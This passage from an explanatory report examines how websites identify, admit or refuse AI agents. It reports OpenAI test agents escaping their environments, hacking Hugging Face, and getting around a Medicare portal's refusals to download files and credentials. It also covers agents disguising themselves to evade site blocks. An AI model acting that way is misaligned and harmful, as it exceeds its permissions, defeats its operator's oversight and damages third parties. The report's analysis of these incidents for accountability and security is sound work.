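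OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents that were misusing the package service, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. They shut it down, made changes and restarted security tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or didn't act on. As at Knight Capital, the record contained a warning that nobody used to stop the system.

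OpenAI now monitors the reasoning that its models write out as they work. By the company's own estimate, this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but an earlier alert helps only if somebody acts on it. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis of the incident. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the alert in June and the days it took to trace the attack.

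### The Medicare statistics portal

A less sophisticated break-in took much longer to come to light. On 18 June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model was looking for figures on public spending on medicines in Australia. Its task, according to Smartmania's Czech news report *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, was to find how much the state of Victoria spends per person on drugs for skin conditions. The model turned to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

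Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal refused some of the agent's requests and the agent found a way around the refusals. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The admission check correctly refused the requests, but the software behind it was too weak to enforce the refusals.

The government called the impact minor because the portal held aggregate statistics and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records. Later findings made the incident look somewhat worse. OpenAI's first statement mentioned health statistics and internal file names, but according to Smartmania, the model had also run commands on the system and downloaded internal files and login credentials. Australian officials at first described the agents' visits to other government websites as normal, but OpenAI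 has since confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, including some non-public data.

OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, from documents tabled on 23 November, that the company had noted the incident internally by 12 August. OpenAI therefore took up to 55 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency that runs the portal. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to establish more facts first. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

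| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Victim knew of the break-in | By 16 July | 10–11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI knew its agents were involved | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Victim knew who was responsible | 20 July | 10–11 September |

### What signed traffic and shared logs would have changed

If OpenAI had signed every request that left its research systems, and the signatures had reached Hugging Face intact, Hugging Face's staff could have called OpenAI as soon as they noticed the attack. They might have called before the attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI could then have stopped the test. Signatures would then have limited the damage as well as speeding up attribution.

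But many of the requests would probably have arrived unsigned. A company normally adds signatures where traffic is supposed to leave its network, and these agents had found another way out. They also sent some traffic through outside services, which would not have passed on OpenAI's signature. An agent that escapes its operator's controls can easily avoid having its traffic signed.

Signatures would have been more likely to help in the Medicare case, because the agent began with ordinary web research. If that traffic had been signed, the portal's log could have shown an OpenAI agent being refused and then opening non-public files. But somebody would still have had to check the log, and apparently nobody noticed the break-in from the existing records of the portal, an old system that the government now plans to replace.

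Shared logs could have helped the companies connect the two halves of the Hugging Face case sooner. The companies eventually did so by comparing credentials, a server name and an account. If they had compared these when Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, they might have made the connection four days earlier. In the Medicare case, better monitoring could have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI noticed the break-in, but not the 29 days in which it knew and didn't tell the agency.

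Engineers are working on some of this. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the latest IETF meeting included a session on tracing what agents do and who delegated the work to them. She asks why people want to identify agents and what identification would mean for those the agents act for. In these two incidents the purpose would have been clear, since the victims needed the operator's name, not any individual user's.

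Signatures and shared logs probably would not have kept the agents out. Better isolation at OpenAI might have, and so might fixing the flaws at Hugging Face and in the portal. OpenAI could also have kept its security tests off after 5 July.

Shared logs would also let outsiders rely less on an operator's own count of its incidents. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI described other incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the security company Irregular as separate. In November California sued OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that the company had admitted to more than 80 losses of control over its agents but made only 27 public. No court has tested the claim, and the larger figure doesn't mean that 80 attacks succeeded.

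### Intent, not identity?

These cases support Reyzelman's objection that identity shows who an agent is but not whether to admit it. Help Net Security's *Your IAM was built for humans, AI agents don't care* (2026) makes a similar point about company systems and, like Silverlock, recommends that they check every step an agent takes rather than only its login.

In *The role of intent in securing AI agents*, Apelblat proposes that an agent should also state its purpose. The system would activate a permission only if that purpose and the circumstances match what administrators have approved. For example, two agents might connect to the same cloud service, with one allowed only to view settings and the other allowed to change them. Apelblat runs Token Security, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

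A stated purpose is only another claim, though. A ticket tout's agent can say that it is booking for a large family, and a misled agent may report the wrong purpose without any sign of deceit. The railway needs something to compare the claim with, such as Ana's signed permission to buy one Friday ticket for up to 120 euros. Checking "intent" then becomes much the same as detailed delegation with a check on every action. The railway also has to know who gave the permission, so it still needs identity.

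The Hugging Face case shows what can happen when a system screens requests without information about who sent them. The company's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but Hugging Face says the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. A responder trying to understand an attack submits the same malicious commands as the attacker using them. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers. With a reliable way to recognise the investigators, the providers might have been able to make an exception.

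### Accountability through incentives

Defenders of identity can also reply that operators have a reason to prevent harm if victims can trace it to them, even when identity doesn't reveal whether a request is sound. Suppose an agent is expected to cause 100,000 euros of damage, and its operator could prevent this for 50,000. If victims can trace one such incident in five and recover their losses, the operator expects to pay 20,000 euros and saves money by doing nothing. If they can trace four in five, it expects to pay 80,000, so prevention is cheaper.

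OpenAI's behaviour after July is consistent with this argument. It has informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Information Age reports that it spends over 500,000 US dollars a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for further cases. Kwon said that the share of its computing power devoted to making models behave as intended had risen substantially, to a "low double-digit percentage". Public attention and fear of new laws may have mattered more than fines. California is asking for 2,500 dollars per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be 200,000 dollars per defendant, less than half of what OpenAI spends on the review each day. A court could count them differently.

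The pressure didn't fix the problem quickly. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the training run continue for two more hours.

Penalties can also discourage operators from reporting incidents. Australia learned of the Medicare break-in because OpenAI reported it. If operators are penalized mainly for incidents they disclose, they have a reason to look less carefully or keep quiet. Signed traffic would reduce this problem by letting victims trace an agent themselves, but an operator that wants to avoid blame may leave its traffic unsigned unless sites reward signing.

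None of this deters someone who sends an agent to break in and can hide or stay out of reach of the courts. Kwon warned the inquiry about such attackers and advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. For the railway, that means fixing flaws quickly and limiting how much of the passenger list any one account can reach, even with valid credentials.

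## Who decides which machines are let in, and who is shut out?

Few site owners have time to investigate every company whose agents visit their sites. Many leave this to the firm that screens their traffic, which keeps an approval list. Cloudflare's list is unusually influential because so much of the web's traffic passes through its network.

### How a machine gets on Cloudflare's list

Cloudflare's list has two main categories. A verified bot works for the company that runs it, as OpenAI's GPTBot does when it fetches and indexes pages. A signed agent takes its instructions from end users, and the service that hosts its browser signs its requests with Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare announced the signed-agent category in August 2025 (Lee, *The age of agents*). The first signed agents from outside Cloudflare were ChatGPT agent, Goose (from the payments company Block), and two cloud-browser services,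 Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

Cloudflare put its own cloud browser, Browser Rendering, in the new category on the same day. The browser doesn't qualify as a verified bot because customers decide where it goes. A Cloudflare tool that uses the browser to scan web addresses does qualify, because Cloudflare directs the tool and gives it a separate signature.

An operator applies for verified status through a form in Cloudflare's customer dashboard. According to Biometric Update, the agent must identify itself securely, behave as it claims to and commit no abuse. Cloudflare's *Building a better internet with responsible AI bot principles* also asks AI companies to publish a contact and the legal entity behind each bot, which a Web Bot Auth signature alone doesn't provide. A critical blog post, Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, says that applicants also need a minimum volume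 of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes an entry when its traffic dies down and restores it when the traffic returns.

Cloudflare's directory has passed 800 entries and receives around 50 applications a week, or about 2,600 a year, which is more than three times its current size. These figures don't show how many applicants Cloudflare refuses.

Cloudflare can also remove a member for misconduct. In August 2025 it took the AI search company Perplexity off the list. Cloudflare accused Perplexity on its blog of using undeclared crawlers, disguised as the Chrome browser, to read pages that sites had closed to Perplexity's declared crawlers. Perplexity denied this and said Cloudflare had mistaken Browserbase's traffic for Perplexity's. Cloudflare investigated the case, decided it and imposed the penalty itself, so a company that depends on the list would want someone independent to hear its appeal.

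### What default settings do with the rest

Cloudflare gives each request a score from 1 to 99, where 1 means the visitor is almost certainly a machine. A site can challenge or block requests with low scores and make an exception for machines on the list. Lee notes that Cloudflare's own signed browser always gets a 1. Signing therefore identifies the visitor as a machine, so an operator that signs depends on the exception to get in.

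Since 15 September 2026, new domains on Cloudflare have had a stricter default setting. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* explains that the default lets search crawlers in but blocks training bots and agents on pages with ads. TinyFish's *The counterparty reflex*, a newsletter from a company that sells web agents, reported before the change that it would also apply to existing free customers who had never adjusted their settings. Site owners can change the setting for each type of bot.

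The setting sorts machines by purpose rather than conduct, so it may block a well-behaved agent working for a customer from a page with ads. This is somewhat at odds with Cloudflare's general advice to admit verified agents. The setting may suit a newspaper that depends on advertising, but a small shop with one banner ad could turn away buyers without its owner having thought about agents.

### One company in several roles

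Cloudflare protects sites from bots and also supplies the companies that build bots. Its *Everything we launched during Agents Week* lists Kitesurf, a browser for agents, and also a search service for them. It is also building wallets for agents and a gateway through which sites can charge them, and its engineers help write the standards for identifying agents.

Suppose Cloudflare's check on the railway's site blocks a developer's agent. The developer could move the agent to Cloudflare's cloud browser, which signs its requests, and give it a Cloudflare wallet. The railway could then collect its fees through Cloudflare's gateway. Cloudflare would have something to sell at every step of solving a problem that its own check created.

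Cloudflare replies that nobody has to buy all of its products. Galilee and colleagues write that the standards are open, that site owners choose their own identity providers and payment processors, and that Cloudflare's products get no preferential treatment. They describe Cloudflare as "one option, not the whole stack". Some of this is easy to confirm, since Akamai checks the same signatures and free software lets a site check them on its own server. Verdict's *Cloudflare launches identity and payment tools for AI agent activity* reports that the names Cloudflare plans to offer agents are optional for both agents and businesses.

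The protocol is therefore open, and anyone who checks a signature from `agents.operator.example` gets the same result. An agent's standing is less portable, because whether its operator counts as respectable depends on a list, and Cloudflare writes the admission policy for its own list. Agent Community calls Web Bot Auth the right foundation but objects to the curated list. It argues that the list is good quality control for Cloudflare's paying customers and also protects Cloudflare's business.

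Site owners also make only some of these decisions. Some read the settings and choose to block agents, but Cloudflare decides for free customers who never open the dashboard. If a million such sites keep a default setting that blocks agents, Cloudflare has in effect made that decision for all of them.

An operator that has lost its place on the list gets little protection from the character of Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, even if he is the man of principle Ingram describes in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*. Prince himself acknowledged the problem in 2017, when he cut off a neo-Nazi website and told his staff that no one should have that power. Publishing the reasons for each refusal and allowing an outside appeal would limit that power more reliably than good character. Competing lists would also help, although a small operator would then have to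 apply to each of them.

### Small developers and home-run agents

Suppose a student writes an agent that looks for cheap train tickets and runs it on her own computer. For a few euros, she can buy a domain and sign the agent's requests. Cloudflare's IETF slides describe signing as "free to deploy", unlike a scheme based on fixed IP addresses, where every address costs money.

Getting on the list is harder. If Agent Community is right about the traffic minimum, she needs visitors' requests to qualify, but many sites will turn her agent away until she does. She may then lose her place during a quiet month, though large operators rarely have either problem.

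The student could rent a browser from a service already on the list, such as Browserbase. Browserbase compares its signature to a passport and says it will assert the "good intentions" of its customers' agents. The signature can't show intentions, but it spares each customer a separate application. The student would have to pay a fee, send her browsing through another company and share a reputation with its other customers, since a site that blocks Browserbase blocks her too.

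Self-hosted software isn't excluded in principle. Goose, an open-source agent designed to run on the user's own machine, was among the first four signed agents. But Goose had Block's backing, so its inclusion doesn't show that a student could get her own agent on the list. Her agent may do better unsigned, because a few searches a day from a home connection look much like her own browsing. If so, the system rewards her for not identifying it.

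### Archives, researchers and people with disabilities

Approval lists can help public-interest machines by helping a site that wants to admit a web archive tell it from an impostor. Cloudflare's slides include web archivers, academic research and RSS fetchers among the machines the company wants to authenticate.

A site can recognise a machine and still not admit it, though. In August 2025 Reddit restricted the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves copies of web pages, because AI companies had been copying Reddit's posts from the archive. Reddit knew who the archive was but objected to what others did with the copies, so signing the archive's requests would not have resolved the objection.

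A historian who sends an agent to collect 500 articles may also run into rules written for companies that copy everything, and it is unclear which of the new categories (search, agent or training) her program belongs in. Cybernews' *Websites slam the door on AI bots, starving them of knowledge* reports a 2025 survey of 1,807 major websites by the security firm ImmuniWeb. The survey found restrictions on AI bots at 81 of 98 leading news sites, over 70 percent of top academic journals and research databases, and 93 of 255 universities. It counted rules against AI crawlers, many of them voluntary robots.txt entries, so it doesn't show that these sites refuse scholars.

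For people with disabilities, the effect depends on where the software runs. A screen reader works inside an ordinary browser on the user's device, so its traffic usually looks normal to the site. But a blind traveller may prefer to book a train through a cloud agent that reads the booking page, asks her for the date and fills in the form. The railway's filter treats that agent like any other, and she then has to prove she is human by solving a visual CAPTCHA, which is the kind of task she wanted help with.

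Developers of new browsers also worry that a filter trained on Chrome and Safari may treat unfamiliar software as suspicious. A site will classify their browser as a bot if they sign its requests, and may classify it as a disguised bot if they don't. A low rate limit would often serve the site better than refusing these groups, because a new browser with a hundred users puts almost no load on it.

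### The refusals of autumn 2026

These questions began to affect consumers after Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. On the night of 20 September, shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon got a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke Amazon's Conditions of Use. GeekWire reported this first, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*.

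Amazon gave GeekWire three reasons: Meta hadn't told Amazon that Muse would use its store, the agent didn't identify itself, and it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta said in its launch material that Muse's browsing would appear as the user's activity, which supports the second reason. The third is less clear, because Meta says that Muse keeps credentials in a virtual computer reserved for each user and that the AI model never sees them. Search Engine Journal found no evidence from Amazon for its concern and no independent check of Meta's account.

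Over the following weeks, users of Muse, xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and an assistant called Instinct reported failures on sites where their agents had worked before. Some of the refusals were accidental. Infobae's *Los agentes de IA prometían hacer compras y reservas* (2026) summarises The Verge's reporting on these failures, and Engadget draws on statements that companies made to TechCrunch.

| Site | What happened to agents | Deliberate? |
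|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocked Muse | Yes |
| JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab | Blocked them from customer accounts, citing security | Yes |
| Yelp | Admitted only those that pay for its data licence | Yes |
| eBay | Banned buying agents that lack its permission | Yes, in its user agreement |
| Walmart | Checks for a human interrupted Muse's shopping | No |
| Zillow | Defences against scraping caught agents it permits | No |
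| Delta Air Lines | Couldn't book flights | Unclear |
| Cars.com, Amtrak | Users reported that tasks failed | Unclear |

Walmart's case is the most telling because the company had agreed to let Muse shop there. A partnership between two companies doesn't automatically change the software that protects the checkout page. Chris Canal, who runs the AI safety evaluator EquiStamp, told The Verge that many of these defences are meant to stop fraudsters and hackers, but agents trigger them anyway.

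Reports differ on whether Delta blocks AI assistants. Infobae writes that the airline prevents them from booking, while Engadget reports only that Delta told TechCrunch it has no integration for outside agents and didn't confirm whether it blocks particular ones. A user can't tell whether her agent is blocked or just unsupported, since it fails either way. A standard refusal message, such as "not allowed here" or "please sign your request", would at least tell her whether to try again.

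### Is an agent the customer's own software?

Meta responded to the refusals by arguing that rejecting a personal agent means rejecting the customer behind it. People have long chosen their own browsers, and shops don't normally ask which one they prefer. In Mint's *Amazon doesn’t want Meta’s AI agent to shop on its site*, a Muse user whose agent had been buying things from Amazon with his approval describes the block as a large company protecting an entrenched advantage.

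The comparison with browsers is partly valid. Cloudflare itself notes that the interests of browser users have long been in tension with those of websites that want people to see their ads. Few people would conclude that readers must therefore let websites choose their browsers.

But a browser does little until its user clicks. Rijo quotes Cloudflare as saying that agents work around the clock without tiring and act in parallel. A site that could serve a thousand shoppers may struggle with a thousand agents that each compare every product. Hosted agents also put a company between the customer and the site, which may hold the customer's password and learn what she buys.

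This supports limiting what the software does more than banning particular brands. If Ana could search twenty trains by hand, the railway has little reason to object when her agent does the same at a similar pace. It has better reason to object to 5,000 searches, an agent that stores her password, or one it can't stop without locking her account. Amazon told GeekWire that shopping software should also respect a service's decision not to take part. That goes further, because it would let a shop refuse an agent that behaves perfectly.

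### When a site gains from refusing

Some sites earn money from the steps that an agent skips. Amazon made more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, and *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* from The Daily Upside puts the expected figure for 2026 at nearly $84 billion. Much of this revenue comes from sellers paying for better placement in search results, which an agent looking for the lowest price may ignore. Platforms could then lose what Srinivasan calls "experiential control", the power to shape how people come across their products.

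Amazon also has its own agents. Alexa for Shopping works inside its store, and Buy for Me buys goods from other brands' websites. Amazon says Buy for Me identifies itself and lets brands opt out, which is what Amazon wants from Meta.

Yet an agent wouldn't get into Amazon's store just by identifying itself. On 22 September Amazon's robots.txt file disallowed 99 named agents from the whole site, including Google's Mariner and Shopping agents. Amazon had already added the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT users to the list in 2025, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI’s ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025). These agents give their names, so Amazon must have some other reason to refuse them. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has complained that shopping agents often show wrong prices, delivery times and stock, but he expects to find ways to partner with some of them.

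Banks may have mixed motives too. *No Clicks, No Ads, No Traffic*, an essay by Enrique Dans in The Good Men Project, suggests that they fear agents that move deposits to accounts that pay more interest. If a customer's 20,000 euros earn 0.1 percent and an agent finds 2.5 percent elsewhere, she gains 480 euros a year and her bank loses a cheap deposit. But a bank that cared only about security would also have reason to block an agent that logs in with her password. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, called shared logins and screen scraping "not secure", which is hard to dispute.

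One way to tell a site's motives apart is to check whether it offers agents a safer way in. A bank that blocks passwords but accepts limited delegation is probably worried about passwords. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* reports that Shopify's rules for its merchants' shops required human review before an agent bought anything. Yelp set a price for access. A site that refuses every agent except its own, whatever the others prove about themselves, needs a stronger justification.

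### What sites pay for

Sites still have good reasons to be strict. Cloudflare lists 14 problems that agents cause, including disputed purchases, shared subscriptions and articles that nobody reads on the page, and Rijo points out that websites bear the cost of nearly all of them. Galilee and colleagues report that well-behaved bots made billions of requests for pages that had not changed since the bots last fetched them. Sites pay to serve these requests and get nothing in return.

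Disputes can quickly cancel the profit from agents' orders. Suppose a shop buys headphones for 114 euros and sells them for 120. A customer says that her agent bought them without permission, and her bank takes the money back. If the shop can't recover the headphones and pays a 20-euro fee, it loses 134 euros and needs 23 good sales to make up for it. The shop would lose money on orders from unknown agents if slightly more than 4 percent of them ended this way.

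In the SEON poll of American adults, 65 percent said they would hold the company behind the agent responsible for fraud, Biometric Update reports. But Barnum warned that customers who hand over their credentials could be responsible themselves. Until somebody settles who is liable, a shop that admits an unknown agent can't estimate how much the risk could cost it.

A partial refusal can make sense. The fashion group Tapestry lets agents browse its brands' sites but not buy, mainly because it fears fake purchases, according to ynet's *המרד נגד ה-AI*. Its shops still appear in agents' comparisons, and customers place the orders themselves.

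Refusing all agents also loses few sales at the moment, because agents still account for a tiny share of purchases. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* predicts little effect on Amazon's sales. Cloudflare argues that blocking stops working once most traffic comes from agents. A smaller shop, whose customers can easily go elsewhere, may have to reconsider sooner than Amazon.

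### Do strict checks make agents less honest?

Bryan Becker predicts that users who are shut out will turn to agents that ignore the rules. His employer, Cloudflare, benefits if sites admit the agents on its list, so the prediction needs independent evidence.

Agents that announced their names to Amazon met a written refusal in its robots.txt file before they opened a page. Muse gave no name, so the file had no rule for it, and Amazon didn't block it until twelve days after Muse launched. A developer who compared the two approaches in mid-September would have concluded that honesty was a disadvantage. But Amazon eventually found Muse, though it hasn't explained how, and the disguise gave Amazon its best argument for the block.

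There is less evidence that consumers switch. A survey by the payments company NMI, cited by ynet, found that only 3 percent of American adults trust AI agents to complete purchases. Most people whose agent fails can finish the order by hand or try another shop. When The Daily Upside asked Muse to shop at Amazon after the block, Muse's reply called the ban unfair, but the agent still would not shop there. The risk is greater with small or anonymous tools, whose makers have fewer contracts and less of a reputation to protect than a company of Meta's size.

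So Becker is probably right about how developers will respond, but he may be exaggerating the response from customers. His argument applies to sites that offer no legitimate way in. When a site gives signed agents better terms, being strict with unsigned ones gives developers a reason to sign their agents.

### How Wikipedia approves its bots

English Wikipedia has admitted bots on conditions for about two decades, and no company decides which ones get in. Under its bot policy, a person who wants to run an editing bot makes a public request that names the operator and describes the task. Anyone may comment. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a small group of experienced volunteers, can then allow a trial, often of about 50 edits, and review the results before approving the bot for that task. The operator must make a new request for a different task.

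The bot edits from its own account, which has to identify the operator. The policy suggests about one edit every ten seconds for ordinary tasks, or at most 8,640 a day, and one every five seconds for urgent ones. Every edit appears in a public log under the bot's name, where any reader can compare it with the approved task. If the bot malfunctions, an administrator can block it at once, and the community can ask the group to withdraw its approval.

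English Wikipedia's bot approval system covers identity, a budget and an audit record with very little technology. Around 300 accounts have bot status, and the approval group has approved well over 2,000 tasks. One bot, ClueBot NG, has undone millions of edits that it classified as vandalism. People who think it made a mistake can report the edit, and another editor can restore the text in seconds.

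The main obstacle to using Wikipedia's task-by-task review elsewhere would be the number of errands, not the number of operators. Cloudflare receives about as many applications from operators in a year as Wikipedia has approved tasks in two decades, but five full-time employees could handle them if each took three hours to review. A Wikipedia bot repeats one task that volunteers have examined, whereas a consumer agent gets a new task each time. If a million people each gave an agent one errand a day and a reviewer spent a minute on each, the reviews would take almost 17,000 hours a day, which would require more than 2,000 people working eight-hour days.

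Public logs wouldn't carry over well either, since Ana doesn't want strangers to read where she travels. A bad edit is also easier to undo than a bank transfer. Wikipedia's approval process covers only bots that edit, so the Bot Approvals Group has no authority over bots that only read pages. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of its most expensive traffic.

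The trial period could still help newcomers. The railway could give any newly signed domain 50 fare searches a day for a month, without requiring a minimum volume of traffic. It could then check the domain's log and raise the limit. A scraper that bought 36 domains would get only 1,800 searches a day that month, and the student with one legitimate agent could start using it the day she finished writing it.

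## What do courts and governments require?

A site can generally block an agent, even one that its own customer sent. In the United States, it is unsettled whether an operator breaks the law by getting past the block. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and the case reached the first federal appeals court to consider whether agents may enter online platforms for their users, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The court ruled for Perplexity on a narrow ground in August 2026, and the suit continues.

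### Amazon's case against Comet

The suit concerns Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and includes an optional AI assistant. According to the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), when a user asks the assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers reply with instructions for the next step.

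Amazon's main complaint is that Comet looks like an ordinary browser. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label in the User-Agent header that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it.

Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Perplexity, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025). In November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a handful of Amazon accounts it managed. It agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies had settled terms. In August 2025 Amazon found Comet's assistant operating in its store and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the assistant. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got past the block. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the label to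 get past it.

Kaba demanded that Perplexity identify its agents and stop presenting Comet as Chrome. He also demanded that Perplexity respect Amazon's decisions about those agents, so Amazon could still have refused an agent that identified itself.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 over its AI agent browser, Comet. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) quotes the complaint's argument that a trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep Comet out because AI agents don't look at advertisements.

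### Who "accesses" the shop?

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law dating from 1984. To win, it has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and obtained information from it. Amazon also has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. It made a similar claim under a Californian law.

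In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept Perplexity's Comet assistant off Amazon while the case went on. Although she had earlier called it a close case, she found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit appeals court put the order on hold before it took effect.

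Perplexity argued on appeal that its computers had never accessed Amazon's, because Amazon's pages went to the customer's computer and only screenshots went on to Perplexity. It compared its Comet browser to Apple's Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without Apple accessing the store's website. In Perplexity's view, the assistant has no intent beyond its user's instructions.

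Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers direct the assistant, whereas Safari doesn't decide where to click. Perplexity had also said that the assistant behaves like an efficient human shopper. Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same court held a company liable because it kept causing messages to be sent on Facebook, with users' consent, after Facebook had told it to stop.

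On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction against Perplexity. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the court regarded the assistant as a tool. It concluded that the customer was using that tool to enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the court didn't count that as entry. *Power Ventures* didn't settle the point because the judges in that case had assumed access without discussing it.

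The court also worried about customers. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, a customer who asked it to shop there might be guilty of helping. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary users to criminal charges. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had raised related concerns and urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

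Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. It argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the court considered this injury vague, especially since customers had chosen to use the assistant. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert listed involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

Smith stresses that the decision is narrow. The court didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, or whether the result would change if Perplexity had more control over the assistant. It also didn't decide whose permission counts when the customer agrees but the shop refuses, because it went no further than the question of access.

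The reasoning would be less help to the company behind Ana's agent, because that agent runs on the company's own servers, which contact the railway directly. A court could more easily find that the company had entered the railway's computers. The same errand might therefore be lawful if the agent ran on Ana's laptop but not if it ran in a data centre, even though the railway would see much the same clicks.

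The opinion is least convincing on the Californian law, which also covers anyone who "causes" a computer to be accessed. That seems to describe a company whose servers direct where the assistant goes next. The court replied in a single paragraph that the customer was still the one using the tool.

### The case since August

Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel of the court's judges. It argued that the three judges had applied the wrong standard of review, and that their ruling should not "occupy the field" where there is so little case law, according to *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (Mealey's, 2026). *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest bid on 10 September and left the decision in place.

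Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Meta's Muse. In it, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. She observes that both the block and the complaint rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

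Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint. The judge indicated at a hearing on 20 November that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had narrowed the suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). Amazon still has to prove those claims. If it can show that Perplexity's own servers contact Amazon when the assistant runs on a phone, the August reasoning would protect Perplexity much less.

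As shops turn to contracts, a shop that can't reach an agent's operator may punish the customer who sent the agent. The notice that Amazon showed Muse users refers to conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon can enforce those conditions against customers, for example by closing their accounts, and the Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling leaves Amazon free to regulate access this way. To sue the operator for breach of contract, Amazon would have to show that the operator had also accepted the conditions. Otherwise it would need a different claim, such as interference with its contracts.

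### Gates up or down

The definition of access in the Perplexity case comes from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His login was valid for that database, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. The Court held that he had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to access the database even though he used it for an improper purpose. It described the test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or can't enter a system or a particular part of it.

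A site that relies only on its terms or a robots.txt file therefore takes a bigger legal risk than one with a working technical barrier. The Court said in a footnote that it wasn't deciding whether contracts or policies could also close a gate, so Srinivasan goes slightly too far in reading the decision to mean that liability depends on bypassing a technical barrier and not on breaking a written policy. Public pages such as the railway's timetable may have no gate at all. The Ninth Circuit took roughly that view in 2022, in a case about copying public LinkedIn profiles.

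Srinivasan argues that cryptographic checks could supply the missing gate. If a site requires a credential for part of its system, a visitor can present a valid one, forge one or bypass the check, and each of these leaves clear evidence. Suppose the railway runs a booking interface for machines and admits only operators with approved keys. An operator that gets in with a stolen key has gone through a closed gate, and the railway can use its log to help prove it.

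The argument is weaker on the railway's ordinary website. The gate there is Ana's password, which her agent can use as easily as she can. The railway could forbid agents in its terms, but then it would be relying on a notice again.

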